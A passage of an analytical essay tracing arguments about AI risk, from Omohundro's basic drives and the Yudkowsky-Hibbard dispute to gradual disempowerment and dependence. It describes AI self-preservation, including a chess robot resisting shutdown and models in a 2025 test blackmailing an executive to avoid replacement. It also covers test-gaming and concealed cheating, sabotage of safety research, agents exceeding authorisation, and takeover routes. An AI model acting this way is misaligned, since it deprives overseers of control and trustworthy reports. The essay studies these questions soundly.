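The psychologist Steven Pinker had similarly argued in *How the Mind Works* (1997) that malevolence does not come automatically with computation, and that engineers would have to build it, as they would vision or common sense. He asked why anyone would need to order a robot not to do harm, when it would be easier never to order it to do harm. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) still listed among common objections the claim that drives for self-preservation and control do not just appear.

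This objection is strong against de Garis's contemptuous artilects but much weaker against Wiener's example, in which the factory owner asked only for bottles and never ordered any harm.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom agreed with the critics that it was a mistake to project human motives onto machines. *Creating Friendly AI* argues that selfishness is an evolved trait and that it is absurd to expect machines to rebel as people do. In a passage quoted in The New Atlantis' *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky traced rebellion to tribal politics, in which people evolved to resent exploitation and low status and to overthrow the chief. A machine without that ancestry would have no such resentment unless somebody put it there.

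Wiener thought that nothing could be both completely subservient and completely intelligent, and he supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters. Bostrom replied, in effect, that slaves are human, whereas a superintelligence could have serving humanity as its highest goal and feel no desire to be free. By the same reasoning, though, it could have making paperclips as its only goal. A mind without human motives would lack sympathy as well as hatred and ambition, and people who dismiss the danger as a projection of human motives onto machines may be counting on that sympathy.

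*Creating Friendly AI* also discusses an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a then-unproved statement about prime numbers, and turns the whole solar system into computing hardware, exterminating humanity along the way. Yudkowsky attributed the example to a sceptic about Friendly AI, but in 2001 he was fairly hopeful that this failure could be avoided. He observed that the example alarms people because everyone in the audience can tell that the behaviour is unfriendly. If programmers could build an AI that fully understood that judgement, it might not have to go wrong in this way.

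### From a harmless goal to a harmful machine

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro gave the fullest account of why a machine with a harmless goal might fight its owners. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper published in a conference volume the following year, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives". He meant tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", not feelings or instincts. His main example, in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a lecture from March 2008, was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The argument runs as follows:

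1. The robot chooses whatever actions it expects to serve its goal best.
2. It can predict what its actions will lead to, including what will happen to the robot itself.
3. If somebody switches it off, it will play no more chess. If somebody gives it a different goal, its future actions will serve that goal instead. It therefore has a reason to prevent both.
4. With more space, time, energy and matter, it could play more chess or better chess. It therefore has a reason to acquire them.
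5. People control the off switch and use many of the same resources. Unless the robot's goal includes their welfare, it has no reason to avoid harming them.

The same steps work with "paperclips" or "proofs" in place of "chess", and the Terrans' argument from unpredictability lacked this generality. If nearly every goal leads to the same conflict, not knowing a machine's goal is a reason for fear. Whitby and Oliver had asked why a machine would make the effort. On this argument, it would do so because power would be useful for whatever it was already doing. Omohundro expected the robot to break into other computers to copy itself, and to behave like a "sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He later wrote, in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016), that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining the logic to friends, while members of Omohundro's own audiences had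 stood up red in the face to dispute it.

Each step of this argument can fail. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a post on a blog hosted by Utrecht University, rejected the argument as applied to the kinds of AI that already existed. An ordinary chess program supports this objection. It searches through board positions, none of which contains an off switch or an electricity supply. However strong its chess becomes, it will not resist its owner, because it considers only chess moves. Steps 1 and 2 require a machine that plans in the world and has some model of its own place there.

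Omohundro argued that capable machines would come to fit step 1. Suppose someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person could drive in circles forever, using up fuel without ever ending up better off. A machine that could modify itself would try to remove such inconsistencies. According to a theorem in economics, an agent without them behaves as if it were maximising a single measure of value, called a utility function. But the theorem does not restrict what the agent values, and the danger depends on that. A machine that prefers to shut down whenever its owner asks can be just as consistent as one that prefers to keep playing chess.

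Omohundro described exceptions to step 3. A machine might add a desire for revenge to its goals, for example, because enemies who knew about it would be afraid to attack. He thought such cases were odd enough to set aside. Bostrom used the same reasoning as step 3 to reach a hopeful conclusion. He argued that a true friend does not want to become someone who would hurt you, so a superintelligence that starts out friendly can be expected to stay friendly. Resistance to change also protects bad goals, so it is very important to get the goal right at the start.

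Step 4 depends on the goal having no upper limit. Suppose a machine expects to make a million paperclips if it cooperates with people. If it tries to seize control, it will make a billion if it succeeds and none if it fails. Trying to seize control then makes more paperclips on average than cooperating whenever the chance of success is greater than one in a thousand. But if paperclips beyond the first million count for nothing, the machine should attempt a takeover only if that is a surer way to get the million than cooperating. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives more extreme exceptions, such as an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

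Limited goals therefore make machines safer, but people may not choose them. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) imagined the chief executive of a company whose AI understands society far better than any person can. The executive cannot follow the AI's reasoning, so tells it to maximise profits. A human manager would balance this instruction against norms such as not killing or stealing. Unless somebody had included those norms in its instructions, the AI would follow them only when breaking them would cost the company money. Step 5 is weakest if somebody has managed to include such norms, and much of the dispute was about how to do so.

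### Asimov's three laws

The obvious suggestion was to give machines rules, and the most famous rules came from science fiction. Isaac Asimov first set out his three laws of robotics in December 1940. The first forbids a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm by doing nothing. The second requires it to obey people unless an order conflicts with the first law. The third requires it to protect itself unless this conflicts with the other two. The laws seem well suited to Omohundro's chess robot because they put self-preservation last.

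Asimov did not intend the laws as a working safety system, and he built his plots from their gaps and contradictions. Roger Clarke, an information-systems specialist, examined the stories to see whether they vindicated the laws and noted various difficulties. In a simple case from The New Atlantis, a robot sees one person about to shoot another and can prevent it only by shooting the attacker, so it breaks the first law whatever it does. Salon's *Mean machines* (2004) concluded that for a roboticist the laws "pose more problems than they solve".

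Obeying the first law too well might lead to machine rule. People constantly harm themselves and one another by smoking, driving and starting wars. A powerful robot that may not let anyone come to harm through inaction would have to stop them, and under the second law people could not order it to leave them alone. The New Atlantis reports that the AI theorist J. Storrs Hall listed this kind of problem among the common criticisms of the laws, along with the more practical one that armies and businesses would have reasons to build robots without them.

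On a lecture slide, *Asimov's Laws in 1942*, Hibbard objected that laws are ambiguous and require judges, and that nobody wants a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". His *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design* compared such laws to the fixed rules of expert systems, an older kind of AI in which programmers tried to write down everything the program should do. Yudkowsky objected that the laws assume a hostile robot and then try to restrain it. He wanted programmers to create a friendly will instead of controlling an unfriendly one. Pinker similarly wondered why anyone would build a robot that needed to be told not to do harm.

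The New Atlantis criticized Yudkowsky's alternative, noting that his description of friendliness as doing what people ask without causing involuntary pain or death is almost identical to Asimov's first two laws. A machine that wants to follow a rule must still work out what the rule requires. For example, a robot babysitter that sincerely wants what is best for a child would still have to decide whether the child may have ice cream.

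### Hibbard's happy humans and the smiling dolls

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), Hibbard proposed replacing laws with emotions. He suggested first building fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more powerful ones, which would learn by reinforcement, receiving a reward when people were happy and a penalty when they were not. The more powerful machines would also learn to predict future happiness, and their main emotion would be unconditional love for all humans.

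Critics in online discussions said that such machines would create huge numbers of smiling dolls, because a doll's smile might earn the same reward as a person's and dolls are much easier to keep smiling. Hibbard answered in 2005 that this objection assumes people can recognise human happiness more accurately than a superintelligent machine can, an assumption he called absurd. He added that the machines should keep relearning what counts as a person and what counts as happiness, and should value long-term satisfaction with life over immediate pleasure.

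Yudkowsky repeated the criticism in a draft book chapter in 2006, asking whether the galaxy would end up covered with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. He compared the problem with a well-known story, possibly a legend, about a neural network that the US Army trained to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days, so the network learned to recognise cloudy weather. In a mailing-list message, *Re: Two draft papers* (Hibbard, 2006), Hibbard complained that the army's network was not his design and that no superintelligence would make such a trivial mistake. He had also replaced hard-wiring with two learning processes in a 2004 paper. The first learned to recognise human happiness and was rewarded when people agreed with it. The second learned to act so as to produce the happiness recognised by the first.

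Yudkowsky replied the next day that the mistake looks stupid only to someone who already knows what the programmers wanted. While the machine is weak, it cannot fill the galaxy with smiley faces, so nobody tells it that this would be wrong. Once it can, it is too late to correct the machine, because a vast number of tiny smiles outweighs a few programmers' frowns.

Hibbard then asked Yudkowsky to choose between claiming that reinforcement learning could not produce intelligence and claiming that it could produce intelligence but not friendliness. Hibbard thought the smiley-face example confused the two claims. In *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006), he argued that the example requires a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley face from a human face. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a later essay on the dispute, describes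 this view as probably the majority opinion among lay people.

In his last message, Yudkowsky separated telling things apart from classifying them in the way people want. He imagined training an AI on fifteen pictures, with three human smiles marked as good and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car marked as bad. The AI must then classify eighteen new things, including two human smiles, three molecular smiley faces, some galaxies and some tiny factories. It can easily distinguish a smiley face from a human smile, but it could group the smiley faces with either the smiles or the dogs, since both choices fit all fifteen examples. In principle there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to divide the new items into good and bad, and the old labels do not rule out any of them. More computing power would not help, because the missing information is what the programmers want. He thought the two-process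 design had the same flaw, since a machine might count tiny loudspeakers saying "Good job!" as people agreeing with it.

Yudkowsky had the stronger argument on the main point. A superintelligence could know that people do not regard smiley faces as happy and still be rewarded for making them. Hibbard's claim about intelligence therefore does not address the danger, which comes from what the machine values rather than what it knows. But Hibbard's continual relearning is a better answer than Yudkowsky allowed. If people can show the machine awkward cases while it is still weak, and can keep correcting it as it grows more powerful, they have a fair chance of catching the error. Yudkowsky's reply is strongest if the machine becomes powerful suddenly, as in an intelligence explosion, or if it learns to hide what it would do.

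Hibbard later moved some way towards the views of his critic, Yudkowsky. In his 2014 book he credited Yudkowsky as a leader in warning about machines that take instructions too literally, and he listed an affiliation with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He still held that machines should learn human values statistically, because people cannot write them down as rules. But he now also worried that a machine might increase its reward by changing the people who judge it. He proposed that the machine judge future outcomes by the values of people at a different time, so that it would gain nothing by changing its judges.

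### Unintended goals in trained models, 2025–2026

AI developers now use methods that resemble both de Garis's and Hibbard's. They choose a score and let an automatic process adjust billions of numbers until the model scores well, though this process is not usually a genetic algorithm. Many also train one network to predict which answers people will approve of and then reward another for producing such answers, which is close to Hibbard's 2004 design.

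In the spring of 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said that an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. This was a mild version of the smiling dolls, because the reward measured whether people liked an answer, which is related to but different from whether the answer was good for them. OpenAI noticed the problem and withdrew the update within days, as Hibbard would have hoped.

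OpenAI also reported in 2025 that models it was training to write software sometimes made the tests pass without solving the problem. When researchers penalised a model for writing down its plans to cheat, it often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Anthropic found that a model which learned to cheat on programming tasks could also behave worse in unrelated ways, including by sabotaging AI safety research, even though nobody had rewarded it for sabotage. De Garis's concern about unpredictable results holds up well here, although the training method is different.

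The closest test of Omohundro's argument came from Anthropic in June 2025. Researchers gave models from several companies control of an email account at a fictional firm and let them discover that an executive planned to replace them. Many of the models tried to blackmail the executive, and some did so to avoid replacement even when the firm's goals had not changed. Instructions against such behaviour made it less common but did not stop it. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the models few other options, and they said they knew of no such case in real use. By 2026, developers were also reporting that agents doing ordinary work sometimes exceeded their authorisation, though usually to complete their assigned task.

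These reports support the fear of badly specified goals much better than the fear of contempt. They are weaker evidence for Omohundro's steps than they first appear, because models do not consistently pursue one goal as his chess robot does, and a small change in wording can change what they do. The blackmail might have come from reasoning about what would serve a goal, or from imitating the human writing the models learned from, which contains many people and many fictional machines who fight for survival. If it came from imitation, human motives could have reached the machines through their training, a possibility that neither Pinker nor Whitby and Oliver considered. Developers have reduced some of these behaviours with further training, but recent models often recognise that they are being tested, so good behaviour in tests is less reassuring.

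## Growing dependence on machines that cannot be switched off

People could also lose control to machines that have no harmful goals and never resist anyone. In this argument, people hand over one decision after another because the machines decide better, until people can no longer take those decisions back. The best-known statement of the argument is in the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the former mathematician known as the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others over seventeen years. *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* jointly published the manifesto under duress in 1995, hoping to end the bombings.

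Kurzweil quoted a passage from Kaczynski's manifesto in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and revealed its author only on the next page. Joy found it in the part of the book that Kurzweil gave him in 1998. Kaczynski had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy felt that he could easily have been the next target. He called Kaczynski's actions murderous and, in his view, criminally insane, but he "saw some merit in the reasoning in this single passage" and felt he had to confront it. He began showing the passage to friends and watching them discover who had written it. A reader can find the passage's prediction about machines plausible without excusing what Kaczynski did.

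Kaczynski supposed that computer scientists had built machines that do everything better than people. If people kept control of the machines, he expected a small elite to rule everyone else. If the machines made the decisions, he thought people would have drifted into that position, without choosing to hand over power or having it taken from them. As society grew more complex and machines more intelligent, people would let machines make more of their decisions because the results would be better. Eventually the decisions needed to keep everything running would be too complex for people to make sensibly. The machines would then be in effective control, because people would depend on them so much that "turning them off would amount to suicide".

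Parts of this argument were old. A writer in Butler's *Erewhon* reckons that people who suddenly lost every tool and machine would be extinct in six weeks. The political theorist Langdon Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) examined the belief that technology has slipped out of human control. But depending on a machine is different from obeying it. A patient may die without a pacemaker even though it doesn't control how they live. The machines Kaczynski described would make society's decisions as well as keep it alive.

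Joy saw the passage as describing unintended consequences, like those of overusing antibiotics. Each prescription may well help the patient, but together they breed bacteria that the drug cannot kill. The comparison supports the idea that sensible choices can add up to a bad result, but it does not show that the result is permanent, because doctors who notice resistance can prescribe less.

### An invented example

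In a hypothetical example, the operators of a country's electricity grid make 1,000 important decisions a year and get 50 wrong. A machine would get only 40 wrong, so they let it decide. The machine improves with experience, while the operators get out of practice and their successors never learn the job properly.

| Years since the handover | Machine's errors a year | Operators' errors if they took over again | Extra errors from switching off |
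|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| 5 | 30 | 100 | 70 |
| 10 | 20 | 200 | 180 |

Keeping the machine is the better choice in every row. Suppose that in year ten the operators discover it also makes 60 decisions a year that keep the grid stable but cut off homes that should have had power. That brings its total to 80 bad decisions a year, more than the 50 that people made before they delegated, so the operators would have rejected the machine at the start. But switching it off now would mean 200 bad decisions a year, and if the grid collapses at 150, they have to keep it running.

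The operators could have kept the ability to switch the machine off by continuing to make some decisions themselves. Suppose they had kept 100 of the 1,000 decisions, and this was enough practice to hold their error rate at 5 per cent. In year ten they would have made five errors on those decisions where the machine would have made two. Being able to switch the machine off is worth three extra errors a year. However, practice helps only if people can still learn to run the grid. If it has become too complicated for anyone to run, as Kaczynski predicted, the operators would have had to keep it simpler from the beginning, which could have meant giving up much more.

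*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes a similar loss of skill. Delegating a task to AI may be reasonable and even efficient each time, but doing so repeatedly wears away the skill. The paper recommends bringing back the practice that AI displaced. It also describes this loss as easier to detect than other harms to learning because performance visibly gets worse, but that is true only if someone tests the doctors without the AI.

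Evidence that experienced people lose skills by using AI is still thin. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews the most discussed case, a study of doctors who look for precancerous growths in the colon. After their hospitals introduced AI, the doctors found such growths in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4 per cent before. But the study covered only nineteen doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and other measures of performance did not fall significantly.

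*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a controlled experiment with logic puzzles, found that participants who had asked a simulated AI assistant for help did worse once it was gone, though some may have asked because they were already weaker. How much people kept reasoning independently mattered more than how often they asked for help, which fits the idea that practice can preserve a skill. The experiment tested learning over a short period, so it cannot show what decades of delegation would do.

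People can lose a skill without losing power. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. On this account, losing a skill makes people less powerful only if they needed it to see the world accurately, to judge it by their own values or to act on those values. The grid operators' loss is serious because they needed their skill to correct the machine.

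### The off switch

In 1997 Warwick responded to the objection that people can always switch a machine off. He argued that a country could not safely switch off its automated defences, and that nobody could switch off the Internet because it is too big and people depend on it too much. He expected people to lose control of the Internet altogether as they gave it more intelligence.

Military systems can be switched off, but having an enemy makes this dangerous. Two countries could in principle remove that danger by switching off their systems together and inspecting each other. The Internet has no single switch or owner, so an agreement between two rivals would not be enough to shut it down. Still, Warwick exaggerated when he called switching it off impossible. In January 2011, during mass protests, the Egyptian government cut almost all of the country's Internet access for about five days,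 which was costly but far from suicidal.

A dispute between the US military and Anthropic in 2026 partly tested Warwick's military case. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese news article based on BBC reporting, describes how deeply the military had built Anthropic's Claude models into its intelligence systems since 2024. Claude sorted satellite and drone images and helped to identify possible targets. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump gave federal agencies about six months to stop using its products.

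The military missed the deadline at the end of August. The next month, in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) reported on a fast-tracked migration to other models. According to 吳, people familiar with the work told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in early October, including in operations against Iran. Officials then confirmed that the military had stopped using it. A former defence official explained that such systems are not "plug and play" and are painful to remove. Later that month, in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) thought it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement.

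The military removed a deeply embedded AI system within about eight months, while using it in operations. This counts against the idea that such dependence was already irreversible. But the military replaced the system with other companies' models, so it showed only that it could change suppliers. Nobody tried to do the same work without AI, which would have been a much harder test.

### Comfort and mistaken choices

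Whitby compared the attraction of cultural reliance to a warm electric blanket. The blanket offers only comfort, so people who valued their independence more could throw it off. The drift into dependence that Kaczynski described would be harder to resist, because people who resisted it would give up better decisions as well as comfort. If a machine found cancers that doctors missed, for example, patients could die because a hospital insisted on human judgement.

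The grid example is also a reply to Whitby and Oliver's objection that machines could dominate people only after many clearly mistaken choices. The operators were right to keep the machine each year, and their one mistake was to stop practising, which looked like a sensible saving. The objection works only if the mistakes are clear while people can still correct them.

*How To Avoid A Robot Takeover*, a part of Whitby and Oliver's paper, recommends failsafes, ethical programming and, perhaps most importantly, leaving final decisions to humans. Whitby and Oliver trusted that those in power would mostly have the good sense to adopt these measures. They did not think the measures were infallible, and they thought a takeover would become much more likely if intelligent machines were everywhere. They wanted close scrutiny of any government order requiring citizens to use a particular technology.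 They also suggested, a little mischievously, that a good way to make sure technology is always with you is to have it implanted, as Warwick had.

When the paper was presented, someone objected that people already live with technology everywhere and no takeover seems imminent. Most people have more electric motors at home than they realize. Whitby (2000) answered in a note that machines which run software and communicate with one another are different, because they could "turn a functional creep into a functional gallop". A networked computer can be given a new function overnight, unlike the motor in a washing machine. He accepted that people might need to limit how widely such machines spread. This concedes a good deal to Kaczynski, because it means that sensible decisions about each machine might not be enough.

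People asked to approve a machine's actions have since done poorly in at least one setting. Claude Code, a tool in which an AI model writes and runs software, used to ask users for permission before many of its actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these requests. In an experiment, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it, while an automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after fifty or more requests.

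In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default on most of its individual and team plans. Kaczynski had predicted that people would give up decisions like these because machines made better ones. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual, but the gap is very large. Users can still go back to approving each action. They also remain more critical of larger questions, rejecting 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval. People may therefore do better with a few important decisions than with hundreds of small ones.

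### Danny Hillis's answer

Joy was so troubled that he flew to Los Angeles to ask his friend Danny Hillis about it over dinner. Hillis had co-founded Thinking Machines Corporation, which built a powerful parallel supercomputer, and was known for thinking about the long term. His foundation was building a clock to last 10,000 years. Joy recalls Hillis answering quickly that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them.

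Hillis was talking about people merging with robots, but his answer also applies to dependence, and it is partly comforting. Gradual change gives people time to notice problems, and they now have good reason to welcome many of the changes they have got used to. Few people who depend on shops would want to grow all their own food, and this dependence is not a mistake just because their grandparents might have called it helplessness.

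But Kaczynski had also predicted that the change would be gradual and that people would accept each step. When people get used to something, they stop objecting to it, but that could be because it is good or because they can no longer imagine an alternative. The more important question is whether they could still go back if they wanted to. The grid operators could easily have gone back in the first year, but by the tenth they had probably got used to the machine too. Hillis's answer makes the change sound less painful, but it gives no reason to think that people would stay in control.

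### Gradual disempowerment

Kaczynski gave a reason to think that people might be unable to take decisions back from machines. He gave none for thinking that machines would decide badly, saying only that nobody could guess how they would behave. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) offers one. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. People steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also have influence because little happens without their work.

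A government that depends on taxing its citizens' work has a reason to keep them educated and productive, and it cannot treat them too badly if its soldiers and police might refuse orders. Rulers who live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to answer to them less. If AI did most of the work and policing, other governments could end up in a similar position. Ideologies have also depended on people, so one that ruins everyone who believes in it has tended to disappear along with them, but machines could go on spreading it.

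All of this could happen even if no machine sought power and each AI system did what its user asked. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to companies that did not, and states would face similar pressure from their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that one part of society could rescue another. If the state taxed AI profits and gave everyone an income, people would have money, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed them.

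*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes published in reply, accepts that this could concentrate power but doubts that it would leave all of humanity powerless. If machines did all the work, their human owners would receive the income. The few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers what was coming and agree to prevent it. The notes estimate that everyone losing power while AI systems reliably do what people intend is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI that doesn't reliably do what people intend.

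A commenter in the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* similarly expected power to concentrate among some humans, provided that certain safeguards held, such as AI systems not getting strong rights before they were fully aligned with human interests. One of the paper's authors replied that serious disempowerment was imaginable even if no safeguard failed completely, and expected the one on AI rights to start failing first. The commenter then asked for one concrete story in which shareholders, dictators and corrupt politicians all lose out along with everyone else. Without such a story, the critics have the better case on whether *all* humans would lose power. Even if they are right, the majority who own no AI companies and run no governments could still lose it.

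According to the notes, handing over decisions may also not be bad at all. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so if machines were reliably on their side, keeping the machines out of power could be a grave mistake. This is a serious challenge to Kaczynski, who treated dependence itself as the disaster. But the argument depends on people being able to tell whether the machines are on their side, which gets harder as their own understanding fades. Another commenter pointed out that a machine could follow someone's immediate wishes, such as a wish not to have cherished beliefs questioned, and still leave that person worse off.

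According to the notes, gradual change would also give people time to respond, with powerful AI to help them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, goes further and expects strong opposition. Jedlička objects that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful resistance. Conflict over AI could begin well before machines ran everything, merely because people expected them to, and could redirect or reverse the trend. History gives good reason to expect resistance. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but mainly to explain why it might fail: people who resist the pressure to automate lose out to those who do not, and AI could help governments stop protests before they start. Resistance would have the best chance early on, while people could still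 do the work themselves.

*Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, an essay defending the paper, says that clever readers often follow the economic argument but avoid its implications for states and culture. This might explain why people would overlook the argument if it were sound, but it isn't evidence that the argument is sound.

### What people had delegated by 2026

Some people already let AI make personal decisions for them. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for ones that might distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their values. Even the most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In some of the worst, users asked the AI's permission for basic daily decisions, or had it write their romantic messages and apparently sent them word for word. A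 few later regretted it and felt the messages had not really come from them.

Moderate and severe cases became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kind of people giving feedback may also have changed. Users gave these conversations more approval than average. Whitby's electric blanket fits this finding, since people may like an assistant that takes over their judgement, at least until they see the results. A company that trains its models on users' approval could then unintentionally make the problem worse.

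Delegation had gone furthest in software, and few other fields came close. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Each instruction set off around ten actions by the AI, and sometimes more than a hundred. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported that new users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that the share rises as they gain experience.

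Kaczynski's account of why people delegate fits this evidence better than his account of how they lose control. In Anthropic's data, 15 per cent of sessions in which the user seemed to be a novice at the task ended in clearly confirmed success, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users with at least intermediate knowledge. Knowing the subject mattered more than knowing how to code. While that remains true, people have a practical reason to keep learning about the work they hand over. They would lose that reason if machines became as good as people at deciding what to do, and keeping up the knowledge needed to overrule them would then be purely a burden, like the grid operators' practice.

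## Self-copying machines and the race to build them

The dependence Kaczynski described would build up over years, giving people many chances to change course. Joy worried more about dangers that might leave them no time to do so. He thought robots, engineered organisms and nanoscale machines differed from earlier technologies because they can copy themselves: "A bomb is blown up only once—but one bot can become many". Joy, Warwick and de Garis also feared that competition would push companies and armies to build machines they knew were dangerous. In both arguments, people might be unable to stop something they had started, whatever the machines wanted.

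### The arithmetic of doubling

Joy took much of his picture of self-copying machines from the engineer Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* (1986) made nanotechnology widely known. Drexler imagined an "assembler", a machine smaller than a living cell that builds things, including more assemblers, a few atoms at a time. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints his calculation of how fast they could multiply. A machine of a billion atoms that places a million atoms a second needs 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, to copy itself. Because each copy also copies itself, the number of machines doubles every 1,000 seconds. The first machine alone could make 36 copies in ten hours, while 36 doublings in the same time produce more than 68 billion machines.

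If they were mostly carbon, those 68 billion machines would together weigh little more than a milligram. Someone who checked the laboratory after ten hours might notice nothing, but about eight hours later the machines would weigh a tonne. This is why Joy thought a single accident could be enough.

The calculation assumes that the machines never run short of energy or material and that nothing destroys them. Whether self-copying runs out of control depends on these surroundings as well as on the machine. If a defence destroys 40 per cent of the machines in each generation, the population still grows, but by a factor of 1.2 instead of 2. If the defence destroys 60 per cent, the factor is 0.8, and 68 billion machines die out in about 31 hours.

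### Knowledge-enabled mass destruction

Joy contrasted genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Atomic bombs had long required scarce materials and closely guarded secrets, and the other two also tended to need large programmes. He expected GNR to need neither big facilities nor rare materials, so that individuals or small groups could do enormous harm with knowledge alone, which he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Joy told an interviewer, Casey Walker, that a disaster could come from a nation, a company, a group or one person, and could begin as an accident.

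Joy's example was Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a grieving molecular biologist releases a disease he has made. He remarked that people were lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician, not a molecular biologist.

Events before 2000 suggest that knowledge alone was not yet enough. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but the anthrax it sprayed over part of Tokyo in 1993 caused no known deaths. Making such a weapon takes practical skill that is hard to learn from a book. AI may be reducing that obstacle. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. This supports Joy's fear about biology, but a plague made with a machine's advice would still be a human crime and would not put machines in charge.

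### The odds Joy quoted

Joy reported two estimates of humanity's chances of survival. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of extinction at at least 30 per cent. Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", but added that people had always accused him of optimism.

Joy did not say what period either estimate covered, but Leslie's covered five centuries. A reviewer, in Times Higher Education's *Apocalypse sooner or later*, was relieved to read in Leslie's book that the chance of surviving that long was "perhaps as high as 70 per cent". That means the risk was perhaps as low as 30 per cent, the figure that alarmed Joy. Spread evenly, a 30 per cent risk over five centuries is about 7 per cent a century. Leslie's estimate also includes nuclear war, disease, pollution and accidents in physics laboratories, so it is not an estimate of the danger from GNR, still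 less from machines taking control.

In *The end is nigh*, Leslie (1996) explained how he had reached a similar number. He began with a 5 per cent risk of extinction within five centuries, which he called a "guesstimate", and raised it to 40 per cent because of the doomsday argument, an idea from the cosmologist Brandon Carter. By Leslie's count, about one in ten of all the people ever born is alive now. Living now is fairly ordinary if humanity dies out soon, but if humanity lasts for many more centuries, perhaps only one person in 10,000 will have lived at this time, and being among them would be a surprising coincidence. Leslie concluded that people should take early extinction more seriously than the other evidence suggests.

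Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives a much higher answer than Leslie's 40 per cent. Multiplying 5 per cent by one in ten gives 0.005, and multiplying 95 per cent by one in 10,000 gives 0.000095, so early extinction would be about 98 per cent likely. Leslie evidently chose a lower figure because he only partly trusted the argument. *Apocalypse not just now*, a review in the London Review of Books, rejected it entirely as a "probabilistic illusion".

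Both of Joy's numbers are degrees of belief, and nobody can check them against a record of past extinctions as an insurer checks the risk of fire against past fires. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, examined 67 such estimates and rated the doomsday argument very low for rigour. They rated individual judgements only slightly higher, and found that every source on the threat from AI relied at least partly on somebody's opinion. Kurzweil's remark is even vaguer, since it fits any risk of disaster below 50 per cent. The two estimates are evidence that informed people took extinction seriously, but its likelihood cannot be worked out from them.

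### What became of grey goo

The best-known danger from self-copying machines was "grey goo". Drexler warned in a 1986 book that tough artificial bacteria able to eat almost anything could spread on the wind and destroy the living world within days. Joy reread the book in 1999 and judged the dangers even greater than Drexler had.

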